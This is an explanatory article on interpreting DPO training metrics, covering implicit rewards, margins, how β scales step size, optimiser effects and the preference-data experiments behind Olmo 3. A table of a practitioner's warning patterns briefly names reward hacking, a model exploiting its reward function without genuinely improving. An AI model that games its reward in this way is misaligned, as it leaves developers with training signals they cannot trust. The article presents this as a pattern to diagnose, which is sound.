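# Reading reward curves in DPO training: margin plateaus, runaway rewards and converging rewards

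## What a DPO run logs, and how to read the numbers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between answers. It is part of post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a separate reward model to imitate human judgements, then has the language model generate answers and adjusts it towards those that the reward model scores highly. DPO trains the language model directly on a fixed file of comparisons, using a loss function that an ordinary training loop can minimise, so it doesn't need a separate reward model or have to generate answers during training.

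Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. A person or another model may have supplied the label. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for the DPO code in the open-source library TRL, gives a simple example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". Real answers often contain hundreds of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

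During training, the software logs a few numbers at regular intervals, and several of them are called "rewards". The name is slightly misleading, because the software calculates each reward from the probabilities the model assigns to answers already in the training data, and nobody scores anything during the run.

### Where the implicit reward comes from

DPO takes its account of preferences from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

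p(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of 2.5 gives about 92%. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing.

The other ingredient is a reference model, written π_ref: a frozen copy of the model, usually from the moment before training starts. The model in training is the policy, π. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

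(average reward of its answers) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence here is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

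Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, works through the algebra line by line, but the gist is short. Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so one can merge them and divide by −β. The task is then to minimise the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Up to a constant, that quantity is the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution

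π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence reaches its minimum when the two distributions coincide, so π_best is the optimal policy: the reference model, reweighted towards answers with high reward. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_best(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) cancels in that difference because it depends only on the prompt. The remaining term for each answer, β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), is the implicit reward. Because this term omits Z(x), an implicit reward of 0 means that the policy and the reference model assign the answer the same probability, whether or not the answer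 is good.

### The loss and its gradient

Write m for the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one:

m = β [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))].

The DPO loss for one pair is the negative log of the probability that Bradley–Terry gives to the recorded preference:

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

The trainer averages this over pairs. Differentiating it with respect to the model's parameters gives

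∇loss = −β × σ(−m) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)].

Gradient descent steps against this gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, while σ(−m) scales the size of the push. This weight is 0.5 at a margin of 0. It approaches 1 for a pair that the policy ranks strongly in the wrong order, and falls towards 0 as a pair becomes well separated, which is called saturation. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight, the model could degenerate.

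In the DPO loss, β only scales the log-ratios. People often call it the "KL penalty", but the loss has no separate KL term and the trainer need not measure KL divergence. β also multiplies the gradient, so changing it changes the size of each step, which matters for the HelpSteer3 runs in the next section.

### The series in the log

Hugging Face's trainer records the following metrics for each logging interval. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Thinking Machines' guide for its training service, lists the loss, rewards, margin and accuracy under slightly different names.

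| Series | Name in TRL | Definition, averaged over pairs | Before the first update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | loss | −log σ(margin) | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| Chosen reward | rewards/chosen | β × log-ratio of the chosen answer | 0 |
| Rejected reward | rewards/rejected | β × log-ratio of the rejected answer | 0 |
| Margin | rewards/margins | chosen reward minus rejected reward | 0 |
| Reward accuracy | rewards/accuracies | share of pairs whose chosen reward exceeds the rejected reward | all ties |
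| Log-probabilities | logps/chosen, logps/rejected | log π of the answer, with no reference subtracted | depends on the model |

The logged margin is already multiplied by β. Dividing it by β gives the log-ratio gap, Δ, which measures how far the policy has separated the two answers, in nats (units of natural logarithm). Two runs with different β can log the same margin but have very different gaps.

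Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen reward exceeds the rejected reward, so it measures whether the policy has moved in the right direction relative to the reference model. Thinking Machines describes it as how often the model prefers the chosen response, which is only loosely true. Suppose the reference model assigns the chosen answer a log-probability of −150 and the rejected one −130, and training raises the chosen answer to −145 while the rejected one stays at −130. The pair now counts as correct, but the policy still assigns the rejected answer a log-probability 15 nats higher.

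### One pair, worked through

This example uses a single pair and β = 0.1. Before training, the model assigns the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −130. After some training, the log-probabilities are −115 and −150.

The chosen answer has gained 5 nats, so its reward is 0.1 × 5 = +0.5. The rejected answer has lost 20 nats, so its reward is −2.0. The margin is 2.5 and the log-ratio gap is 25 nats. The loss is log(1 + e^(−2.5)), about 0.079. The gradient weight is σ(−2.5), about 0.076, which is less than a sixth of its starting value, so this pair now contributes little to further training.

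Those modest rewards correspond to enormous changes in probability. An increase of five nats makes the chosen answer about 150 times as likely as before, and a decrease of 20 nats makes the rejected answer nearly 500 million times less likely. Even so, at a log-probability of −115, the model would practically never produce the chosen answer word for word. The pair is evidence of the direction in which the model changed, but it doesn't show how that change spreads to the answers the model does write.

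The chosen answer's initial 10-nat lead adds nothing to the reward margin, because the reference model has the same lead. Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are the same network, so every reward is 0, every margin is 0 and every loss is ln 2. Every pair is therefore tied. Hugging Face's strict definition counts an exact tie as a miss, so accuracy can start at 0. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts each tie as half, so accuracy starts at 50%.

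A margin clearly away from zero at step 0 means that the two sets of log-probabilities do not come from the same model under the same conditions. Someone may have loaded a different checkpoint as the reference, or precomputed the reference values with a different chat template. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may also have been active in one pass, though TRL disables it by default. A nonzero starting margin is expected when a resumed run keeps its original reference model. The first printed row is also often not step 0, because TRL logs every ten steps by default, and by then the model has already begun to change.

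Margin and accuracy can depend heavily on the reference model. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs about following instructions, then on pairs about honesty, using the model at the start of each stage as that stage's training reference. The honesty stage therefore started with a margin of 0. Measured against the original model, the same checkpoint had a margin of 7.471 and an accuracy of 84.3% on honesty pairs before any honesty training.

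### What a margin leaves out

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so it is the same however that difference arose. Here are three ways the pair above could reach a margin of 2.5 at β = 0.1.

| Route | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Chosen reward | Rejected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises | −120 to −95 | −130, unchanged | +2.5 | 0 |
| Rejected falls | −120, unchanged | −130 to −155 | 0 | −2.5 |
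| Both fall | −120 to −135 | −130 to −170 | −1.5 | −4.0 |

The loss is 0.079 and the gradient weight 0.076 in every row, but if both rewards fall, the model has become about three million times less likely to give the answer the annotator preferred. The chosen answer's reward has a ceiling because no probability exceeds 1, and a later section works out that ceiling. According to Hugging Face's documentation, DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing rejected answers rather than by promoting chosen ones. Lambert describes both probabilities falling, with the rejected answer's falling further.

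*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) shows that a larger margin does not guarantee a better model. Tang trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for customer-service tasks on 161 preference pairs, in 16 configurations, and reported three of them in detail. Accuracy was similar in all three, at 0.93, 0.91 and 0.94. The run with the smallest margin, 2.83, had a chosen reward of +0.03 and improved the model's benchmark score. The run with a margin of 3.93 had a chosen reward of −0.28 and collapsed on banking tasks. The run with the largest margin, 5.05, had a chosen reward of −1.16 and lost much of the model's earlier ability on airline and retail tasks. Learning rate, β and training length also varied between the runs, so the comparison cannot establish what caused the damage.

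The average margin also hides how much margins vary between pairs. A batch in which every pair has a margin of 2.5 logs the same average as one in which half the pairs are at +6 and half at −1. In the uniform batch, accuracy is 100% and the mean loss is 0.079. In the split batch, accuracy is 50% and the mean loss is about 0.66, only slightly below its value at the start of training.

The log gives a rough check on how much the margins vary within a batch. Because the loss curve is convex, the average loss over a spread of margins is always higher than the loss at the average margin. In a sample log from walkinglabs' *Training Metrics*, a page from an online course, step 45 has a margin of 1.5632 and a loss of 0.2103. If every pair had that margin, the loss would be 0.190. The difference is small, so the pairs' margins are fairly close together. A large difference would mean that some pairs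 have margins far below the rest.

Bhandari and colleagues found that the mean margin can rise while accuracy falls. In one of their sequences, the model trained first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, using pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Over the harmlessness stage, the mean margin on helpfulness pairs rose from 0.622 to 1.230, while accuracy on those pairs dropped from 67.3% to 57.4%. More pairs were ranked wrongly, but large gains on others raised the mean. In a different sequence, they measured the margin by log-probability per token, without a reference model, and sorted pairs by how strongly the policy favoured the chosen answer after the first stage. The mean gain during the second stage was 0.314, but the strongest quarter gained 0.805 and the two weakest quarters gained about 0.1 each.

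### Training curves and held-out curves

A trainer can compute each of these metrics on the current training batch or on pairs held out from training. The training and held-out values should stay fairly close during the first epoch (the first pass through the data), because the trainer scores each batch before updating on it. From the second epoch onwards, the training margin also includes whatever the model has memorised about individual pairs.

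By default, TRL trains for three epochs and runs no held-out evaluation. A default run therefore logs only training curves, and the last two thirds of each curve cover pairs the model has already trained on.

Even in the first epoch, a model may train on the same answer more than once. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a preference dataset with four candidate answers per prompt. The researchers turned each set of four into three pairs that share one chosen answer, so the model may have already trained on that answer twice when it reaches the last pair. They saved a checkpoint for each epoch and kept the one with the best validation loss, which was generally the first.

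Held-out loss can also rise while held-out accuracy barely changes, because a few pairs misranked by a large margin can add a lot to the loss. A pair with a margin of −5 adds about 5.0 to the summed loss, as much as 63 pairs at +2.5.

Both kinds of curve are also computed on fixed text that the model in training didn't write, so one finds faults in the model's own answers by generating some and reading them. For example, when the Community Alignment researchers tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for one set of values with β = 0.05, it ended its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself. They raised β to 0.2 for that case.

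### Why β = 5 is not fifty times β = 0.1

Everything so far assumes standard DPO, in which the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A popular variant, length-normalised DPO, divides that sum by the number of tokens. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of models, reports that only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint, in a comparison with standard DPO and a related method called SimPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) and *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small model, both use the length-normalised loss with β = 5.

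A β of 5 can't be compared directly with TRL's default of 0.1, because the 5 multiplies a per-token average and the 0.1 multiplies a sum over tokens. If both answers in the worked pair are 100 tokens long, the chosen answer has gained 0.05 nats per token and the rejected answer has lost 0.20. Multiplied by 5, these give rewards of +0.25 and −1.0, a margin of 1.25 and a loss of about 0.25. The model's probabilities are the same as before, but the margin is half that of the summed version and the loss is about three times as high. If the answers were 400 tokens long, the same total shift of 25 nats would give a margin of 0.31.

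For two answers of equal length, dividing the per-token β by that length gives the equivalent summed β. A per-token β of 5 is therefore equivalent to a summed β of 0.1 at 50 tokens, but to 0.01 at 500 tokens, which is looser than the usual default.

In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) made such a conversion for their experiments by multiplying a summed β of 0.05 by the median answer length in the training data. The result was 18.225 for the HelpSteer3 dataset, where the median is 364.5 tokens, and 13.6 for HelpSteer2, where it is 272. They caution that this matches only the size of the numbers and does not produce an equivalent KL penalty when lengths vary.

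The chosen and rejected answers usually differ in length, and then no fixed factor converts summed margins to averaged ones. If a chosen answer of 400 tokens and a rejected answer of 100 tokens both gain 0.05 nats per token, then at β = 0.1 the summed version logs a margin of 1.5, only because the chosen answer is longer, while the averaged version logs 0. *Limite 1B* cites this bias as its reason for dividing by length.

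In TRL, the averaged form is called "sigmoid_norm". NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* documents an equivalent switch, preference_average_log_probs. Anyone comparing reward curves from two runs first has to check this setting, β and the reference model.

### The practitioner's rules

Papers rarely explain how to read a DPO log in the middle of a run. That advice is found in blog posts and course notes, and Chris von Csefalvay's post *The post-training instrument cluster* (28 December 2025) is unusually explicit. It covers monitoring for DPO and for two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. According to the post, accuracy approaches 1 in a healthy DPO run and the margin increases, whether because the chosen reward rises, the rejected reward falls, or both. The post also describes four patterns that call for attention.

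| Pattern | Suggested cause | Advice or comment |
|---|---|---|
| The margin plateaus early | The learning rate is too low, or the run has exhausted the signal in the dataset | People overestimate how much signal a preference dataset holds |
| The chosen reward keeps climbing without limit | Reward hacking: the model exploits the reward function and does not genuinely improve | Check the KL divergence, which is probably too high |
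| Chosen and rejected rewards approach each other | The model is losing its ability to tell the answers apart, through catastrophic forgetting or too high a learning rate | None beyond the diagnosis |
| Rewards show high variance | The optimisation is unstable | Lower the learning rate or raise the KL penalty |

Von Csefalvay recommends raising β or lowering the learning rate if the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model grows without bound, and lowering β if it stays near zero throughout training. Hugging Face's list of DPO metrics doesn't include KL divergence, so following this advice requires measuring it separately, by sampling answers from the policy and comparing their probabilities under the two models.

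## A margin held down by step size: the HelpSteer3 sweep

Von Csefalvay's post lists a low learning rate as one cause of an early margin plateau. But in DPO, β also affects the size of each step. Kruzhilov (2026) showed this in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* by training the same model at many values of β with a fixed learning rate.

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, on 36,299 pairs from HelpSteer3, a public set of human-labelled comparisons. He used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The optimiser was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the weights. Each run lasted six epochs, about 9,000 steps of 24 pairs, and the learning rate peaked at 2 × 10⁻⁴ before decaying towards zero. Kruzhilov estimated KL divergence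 from eight sampled answers to each of 256 held-out prompts.

The main comparison used four values of β, with five random seeds for each. The final KL divergence per token was 0.04 at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. The policy moved least at the smallest β and furthest at an intermediate value. If β were simply a KL penalty, the smallest value would allow the most movement.

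Kruzhilov then extended the sweep to 14 values, with one to five seeds each. The table shows results on held-out pairs for eight of them. The last two columns, calculated from the mean gap, give the margin a trainer would log and the gradient weight σ(−m) of a pair with exactly that margin.

| β | KL per token | Mean log-ratio gap Δ (nats) | Logged margin, βΔ | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
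| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 16.2 | 0.008 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.353 | 28.1 | 0.028 | 0.49 |
| 0.002 | 0.833 | 122 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 0.540 | 75.1 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 0.04 | 0.130 | 29.4 | 1.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.075 | 0.066 | 21.9 | 1.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.010 | 12.3 | 3.69 | 0.02 |

As β increases through the 14 values, the gap and the KL divergence rise and then fall, but the logged margin keeps rising. The margin is most misleading when comparing the first and last rows. The run at β = 0.0005 separated the answers further than the run at β = 0.3 and had four times the KL divergence. But the run at β = 0.3 logged a margin about 450 times as large, so someone watching the logs would call it healthy and the run at β = 0.0005 stuck.

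### β as a step-size factor

Differentiating the DPO loss with respect to the gap gives

∂loss/∂Δ = −β × σ(−βΔ).

The β inside σ determines how large the gap must become before the pair saturates, while the β in front scales every step. At the start of training Δ is 0 and the derivative is −β/2, so the first gradient at β = 0.0005 is a twentieth of the one at β = 0.01. Under SGD, that has the same effect on the first step as dividing the learning rate by 20. Kruzhilov divided each run's logged initial gradient by its β, and the results agreed to within about 2% across the four values of β.

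The effect on the gap itself follows from one more step of algebra. Let η be the learning rate and g the length of the gradient of Δ with respect to the weights. An SGD step moves the weights along that gradient by a distance η × β × σ(−βΔ) × g, and each unit of distance raises Δ by g. One step therefore increases the gap by approximately

η × g² × β × σ(−βΔ).

This is exact only for a single pair and a small step. In a real batch, an update for one pair also moves the others, sometimes in the opposite direction.

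### Where training stalls

Kruzhilov models the end of progress with a stopping tolerance, τ. Training on a pair effectively stops when the size of the derivative, βσ(−βΔ), falls to τ. This one number stands in for the noise from random batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of steps. Writing out σ gives

β/(1 + e^(βΔ)) = τ, so e^(βΔ) = β/τ − 1,

and the gap at which training stalls is

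Δ* = (1/β) × log(β/τ − 1).

If β is at most 2τ, the derivative starts at or below the tolerance, and the model predicts no progress. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone. Above this range, Δ* rises steeply, peaks at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines, because pairs with a larger β saturate at a smaller gap.

The peak in the HelpSteer3 sweep lies between β = 0.0025 and 0.003, which implies a τ of about 0.0006 and a dead zone that ends at β = 0.0012. The stalling gap Δ* is about 424 nats at β = 0.002, 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1. The corresponding logged margins are 0.85, 2.8 and 5.1. The logged margin is βΔ* = log(β/τ − 1), so it always grows with β. From β = 0.002 to β = 0.1, the policy's real separation of the answers falls by 88% while the logged margin grows sixfold.

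The formula also shows that runs stall for different reasons on either side of the peak. At the stalling point, the gradient weight σ(−βΔ*) equals τ/β. At β = 0.002 the weight is 0.3, more than half its starting value of 0.5, so the pair is far from saturated and the run stalls because the steps are too small. At β = 0.1 the weight is 0.006, and the run stalls because the pair has saturated.

The model predicts the shape of the sweep better than its details. β = 0.001 lies inside the predicted dead zone, yet that run reached a KL divergence of 0.35 and a mean gap of 28 nats. Even β = 0.0005 produced a mean gap of 16 nats, because small gradients and noisy updates still move the weights. The predicted heights are also too large. The measured mean gap was 122 nats at β = 0.002, where the model predicted 424, and 75 nats at β = 0.01, where it predicted 275. The formula describes a ceiling for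 one pair, while real pairs vary widely. At β = 0.0025 the median gap was 87 nats, but 5% of pairs exceeded about 700. Kruzhilov also estimated τ from the same sweep the formula is meant to explain, so the close fit to the sweep's shape is a consistency check, not an independent test.

The peak helps explain why people describe β in contradictory ways. Thinking Machines recommends starting at 0.1 and describes higher values as more conservative. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a separate β for each pair, says smaller values give softer updates and keep the policy closer to the reference. In this SGD sweep, Thinking Machines' description holds above β ≈ 0.003, and *SP^2DPO*'s holds below it.

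### Matching losses from different models

The loss depends only on the product βΔ, so a gap of 100 nats at β = 0.01 and a gap of 50 nats at β = 0.02 both give a logged margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313. Kruzhilov found pairs of real runs that come close to this.

One pair used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-rated answers, with the same Qwen model and SGD. The first run had β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻³; the second had twice the β and half the learning rate. Averaged over four seeds, their validation losses after six epochs were nearly equal, at 0.5210 and 0.5219. Their KL divergences differed about threefold, at 0.814 and 0.278 per token.

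The models also gave answers of different quality. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate was about 49% for the run with β = 0.01, which had moved further from the reference, and 62% for the run with β = 0.02, a gap of about 14 percentage points. The β = 0.01 run also scored about two points lower on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed explicit instructions.

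The losses converge because the product of β and the learning rate is the same in both runs. At first, the gap grows at about the same rate in each, so the run with the larger β has the larger logged margin and the lower loss. That run saturates sooner and slows down, and the other catches up in logged margin by opening a gap about twice as large. This is only a tendency. Kruzhilov reports that on HH-RLHF, an older and noisier preference dataset, two runs matched in the same way had validation losses that differed by up to 0.03, and their training losses stayed apart. On HelpSteer3 the losses matched, but the KL divergences differed about tenfold.

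To compare runs with different β, Kruzhilov also calculates the loss on held-out pairs from the policy's log-probabilities alone, with β set to 1 for every run. This loss was lowest where the gap was largest.

Even at a single β, validation loss is a poor way to choose a learning rate. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on grids of learning rates and β values. Within each β, they ranked the learning rates by validation loss and again by results on eleven benchmarks. The correlation between the two rankings varied with model size, from −0.67 to 0.67. Correcting for β makes losses comparable as measures of preference fit, but a better fit may still not produce better answers.

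### What AdamW hides

Most DPO runs use AdamW, not SGD, and AdamW removes much of β's effect on step size. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) states the general result that multiplying the whole loss by a constant leaves Adam's update unchanged, because the constant cancels in the division.

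The cancellation is incomplete because AdamW adds a small constant, ε, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Let m and v be the running averages with β factored out. The update is then

−η × m/(√v + ε/β).

When β is large, ε/β is negligible and the update barely depends on β. When β is very small, ε/β dominates and the update becomes proportional to β, as under SGD. The crossover is at β = ε/√v, where the update is half its full size.

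Kruzhilov estimated the crossover from the gradient logs of a Qwen3-4B run on UltraFeedback, with PyTorch's default ε of 10⁻⁸. At the start of training, the crossover was at a β of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, and steps would have been 10% smaller at a β of about 6 × 10⁻⁶. Both thresholds fell as the gradients grew. In separate AdamW runs, models trained with β of 10⁻⁶ or less stayed close to the reference, with loss near 0.693, while a model trained with β = 0.001 clearly learned. The usual range of 0.01 to 0.2 is therefore far above these thresholds.

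A larger ε changes that conclusion. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the OLMo 2 models, notes that some popular training code defaults to 10⁻⁵. The crossover is proportional to ε, so this default raises it a thousandfold. The Qwen run would then lose 10% of its initial step size at β ≈ 0.006. The 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, a second model in Kruzhilov's analysis, would do so at about 0.1, TRL's default β.

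With AdamW and a normal ε, changing β from 0.1 to 0.01 mainly changes where pairs saturate, so a lower β lets the policy move further, as the usual account predicts. Moving further does not necessarily improve the answers. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that lowering β generally improved AlpacaEval 2 results for two 7-billion-parameter models until β became too small. A later section discusses β as a limit on drift.

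AdamW can also hide saturation. If the gradients of all pairs shrink together, its running averages eventually shrink too, and the updates can stay almost full-sized. Within a batch, though, a pair with a weight of 0.01 still contributes far less than one with a weight of 0.5, so late in a run the pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly can dominate the updates.

### What a normalised loss changes

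Kruzhilov proposes dividing the DPO loss by β and shifting it so that it starts at zero:

normalised loss = (1/β) × log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2).

The derivative with respect to Δ is now −σ(−βΔ), which is −0.5 at the start of training for any β. In the stopping model, this removes both the dead zone and the peak, and the stalling gap grows in proportion to 1/β. The loss also becomes more informative. In a single-seed version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the normalised training losses ended at −17.5 for β = 0.01 and −9.0 for β = 0.02, whereas the standard losses had overlapped.

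The same policy minimises both the new loss and the old one, because the losses differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. Under SGD, standard DPO makes the same updates if its learning rate is the normalised loss's learning rate divided by β. In Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 test with eight seeds, the length-controlled win rate was 54.7% for standard DPO and 55.5% for the normalised loss, a difference that was not statistically significant. On UltraFeedback, each normalised run scored about the same as its standard counterpart, including the run that had drifted too far. The change makes β and the learning rate easier to tune separately, but both still need to be chosen.

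Under AdamW, switching to the normalised loss barely changes the updates in the usual range of β, except through gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a set limit. Based on Kruzhilov's measurements, the normalised gradient at the start of a HelpSteer3 run is about 125 long. Mahadik and colleagues clipped at 1.0, a common setting, which would shrink that first gradient more than a hundredfold. Anyone switching to the normalised loss therefore has to reconsider the clipping limit as well as the learning rate.

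### Telling the plateaus apart

A policy may have moved even if its margin is flat. At β = 0.0025, Kruzhilov's policy had moved further than in any other HelpSteer3 run, but its held-out margin was only 0.38. Dividing the margin by β, and measuring KL divergence if possible, shows whether the policy has stayed still.

If it has stopped, the next thing to check is saturation. For a single pair, the gradient weight equals 1 − e^(−loss). For a batch, the same formula applied to the mean loss gives an upper limit on the average weight. A training loss of 0.08 means an average weight of at most 0.077, so most of the signal in those pairs has gone. A training loss near 0.693 with all margins close to zero means the weights are still near 0.5 and nothing has saturated. This check needs the training curve because the gradients come from the training pairs, and a held-out margin can flatten while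 the training margin is still rising. The next section covers plateaus that come from the data.

A third possibility is that the learning rate has reached zero, which stops every run however much signal remains. This can be checked on the learning-rate curve, which trainers normally log too. Kruzhilov makes the same point about τ, that one can't infer a meaningful tolerance from a plateau that appears only after the learning rate has become negligible. A simple test is to resume from a checkpoint on the plateau with the learning rate back at its peak. If the margin climbs again at its old pace, the schedule was holding it down.

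| Cause of the plateau | What the logs show | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Steps too small | Weights near 0.5; the gap grows slowly even at the peak learning rate | Raise the learning rate |
| Decayed schedule | Weights still high; the curve flattens as the learning rate nears zero | Use a longer schedule, or resume with a higher rate |
| β too small for the optimiser | Loss near 0.693, a very small gradient norm and KL near zero | Raise β; under SGD, raising the learning rate also works; under AdamW, also check ε |
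| Saturation | Low training loss and weights near zero, with the learning rate still high | Stop, or lower β if a larger gap would improve the answers |

According to the stalling formula, the choice of remedy matters. Doubling the learning rate doubles the effect of each gradient, which halves τ if the noise stays the same. The next table compares this with halving β, starting from τ = 0.0006.

| Starting β | Stalling gap Δ* | After doubling the learning rate | After halving β |
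|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 847 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 867 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 348 | 398 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 58 | 88 |

These figures overstate the gains from a higher learning rate because larger steps also add more noise, and the formula's heights already exceeded real averages. Comparing the rows is still useful. At β = 0.002, doubling the learning rate doubles the gap, while halving β puts the run in the dead zone. At β = 0.1, the pairs have already saturated, so doubling the learning rate adds only 7 nats, while halving β adds 37.

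Von Csefalvay's advice to lower β when KL divergence stays near zero therefore works when β is above the peak, but makes matters worse if β is already below it. The advice is safer under AdamW, where the β values below the peak are usually far smaller than any in normal use.

Because the learning rate and β interact, tuning them one after the other can mislead. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) chose a learning rate at β = 0.2, then varied β at that learning rate and found β = 0.2 slightly better than the alternatives. A search in that order may favour the β it started from. Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching over both together, on the intended model and data. For their 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best setting from one preference dataset was the worst of the nine they compared on another.

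Among the sweep's 4-billion-parameter models, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best model would win roughly 84% of comparisons with the worst. The worst settings left the model below its starting checkpoint. After 600 of about 2,000 steps, the benchmark ranking of the settings correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 and 0.90, depending on model size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the setting that led at step 600 was also the best at the end. Someone who suspects that small steps are holding down the margin can therefore try a few higher learning rates for about a third of the planned training and pick the best by comparing the models' answers rather than their margins.

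## A margin that stops when the data is used up: Olmo 3

Von Csefalvay's other explanation for an early plateau is that the run has used up the signal in its dataset. If so, more preference pairs should help. The Allen Institute for AI tested different amounts of preference data while building Olmo 3, its family of open models from late 2025, and found that adding pairs beyond a certain point lowered some scores.

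### Pairs from a strong and a weak model

Olmo 3 has two main versions. Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For Think's DPO pairs, the team gave each prompt to two models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. The model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answer and the one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer. The team assigned these labels by model size, without comparing the two answers.

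This recipe comes from Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that DPO can improve a model even when the chosen answers are no better than the model's own, as long as they are better than the rejected ones. SFT on the same chosen answers would not help, and might make the model worse.

Their simplest test counted bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs that favoured three headings over two, it averaged 81.1. The model had learned to add headings, and it added far more than any answer in the data contained. Reversing the labels brought the average down to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1.

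The recipe also worked on ordinary tasks. Geng and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter SFT model that averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Training it on pairs from two small Qwen 2.5 models (3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters) raised the average to 63.4. Training it instead on the original Tülu 3 pairs, which GPT-4o had selected from the answers of much stronger models, raised the average to 63.0.

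*Olmo 3* reports the same contrast between SFT and DPO. Further SFT on the 32B model's answers lowered a development model's average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO that paired those answers with the 0.6B model's raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. For Instruct, the team also used pairs ranked by a GPT judge, and the choice of rejected answers in those pairs mattered a great deal.

| Preference data for a 7B Instruct development model | Average benchmark score |
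|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| Pairs from the previous model, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| New judged pairs, with a better judge and newer models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Size-labelled pairs only | 57.6 |
| Size-labelled and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Better models and a better judge did not raise the scores at first, probably because both answers in a typical pair were now good. The scores rose once the team made the rejected answers worse. But when Geng and colleagues compared 21 datasets, the benefit grew with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off.

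### Scores that peak at different amounts of data

*Olmo 3* compares training runs on different numbers of size-labelled pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose up to about 75,000–100,000 pairs, after which more data hurt or did not help. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had not levelled off when the other two began to drop. The paper plots task scores for this experiment, not reward curves, so it does not show what the margin was doing when the data stopped helping.

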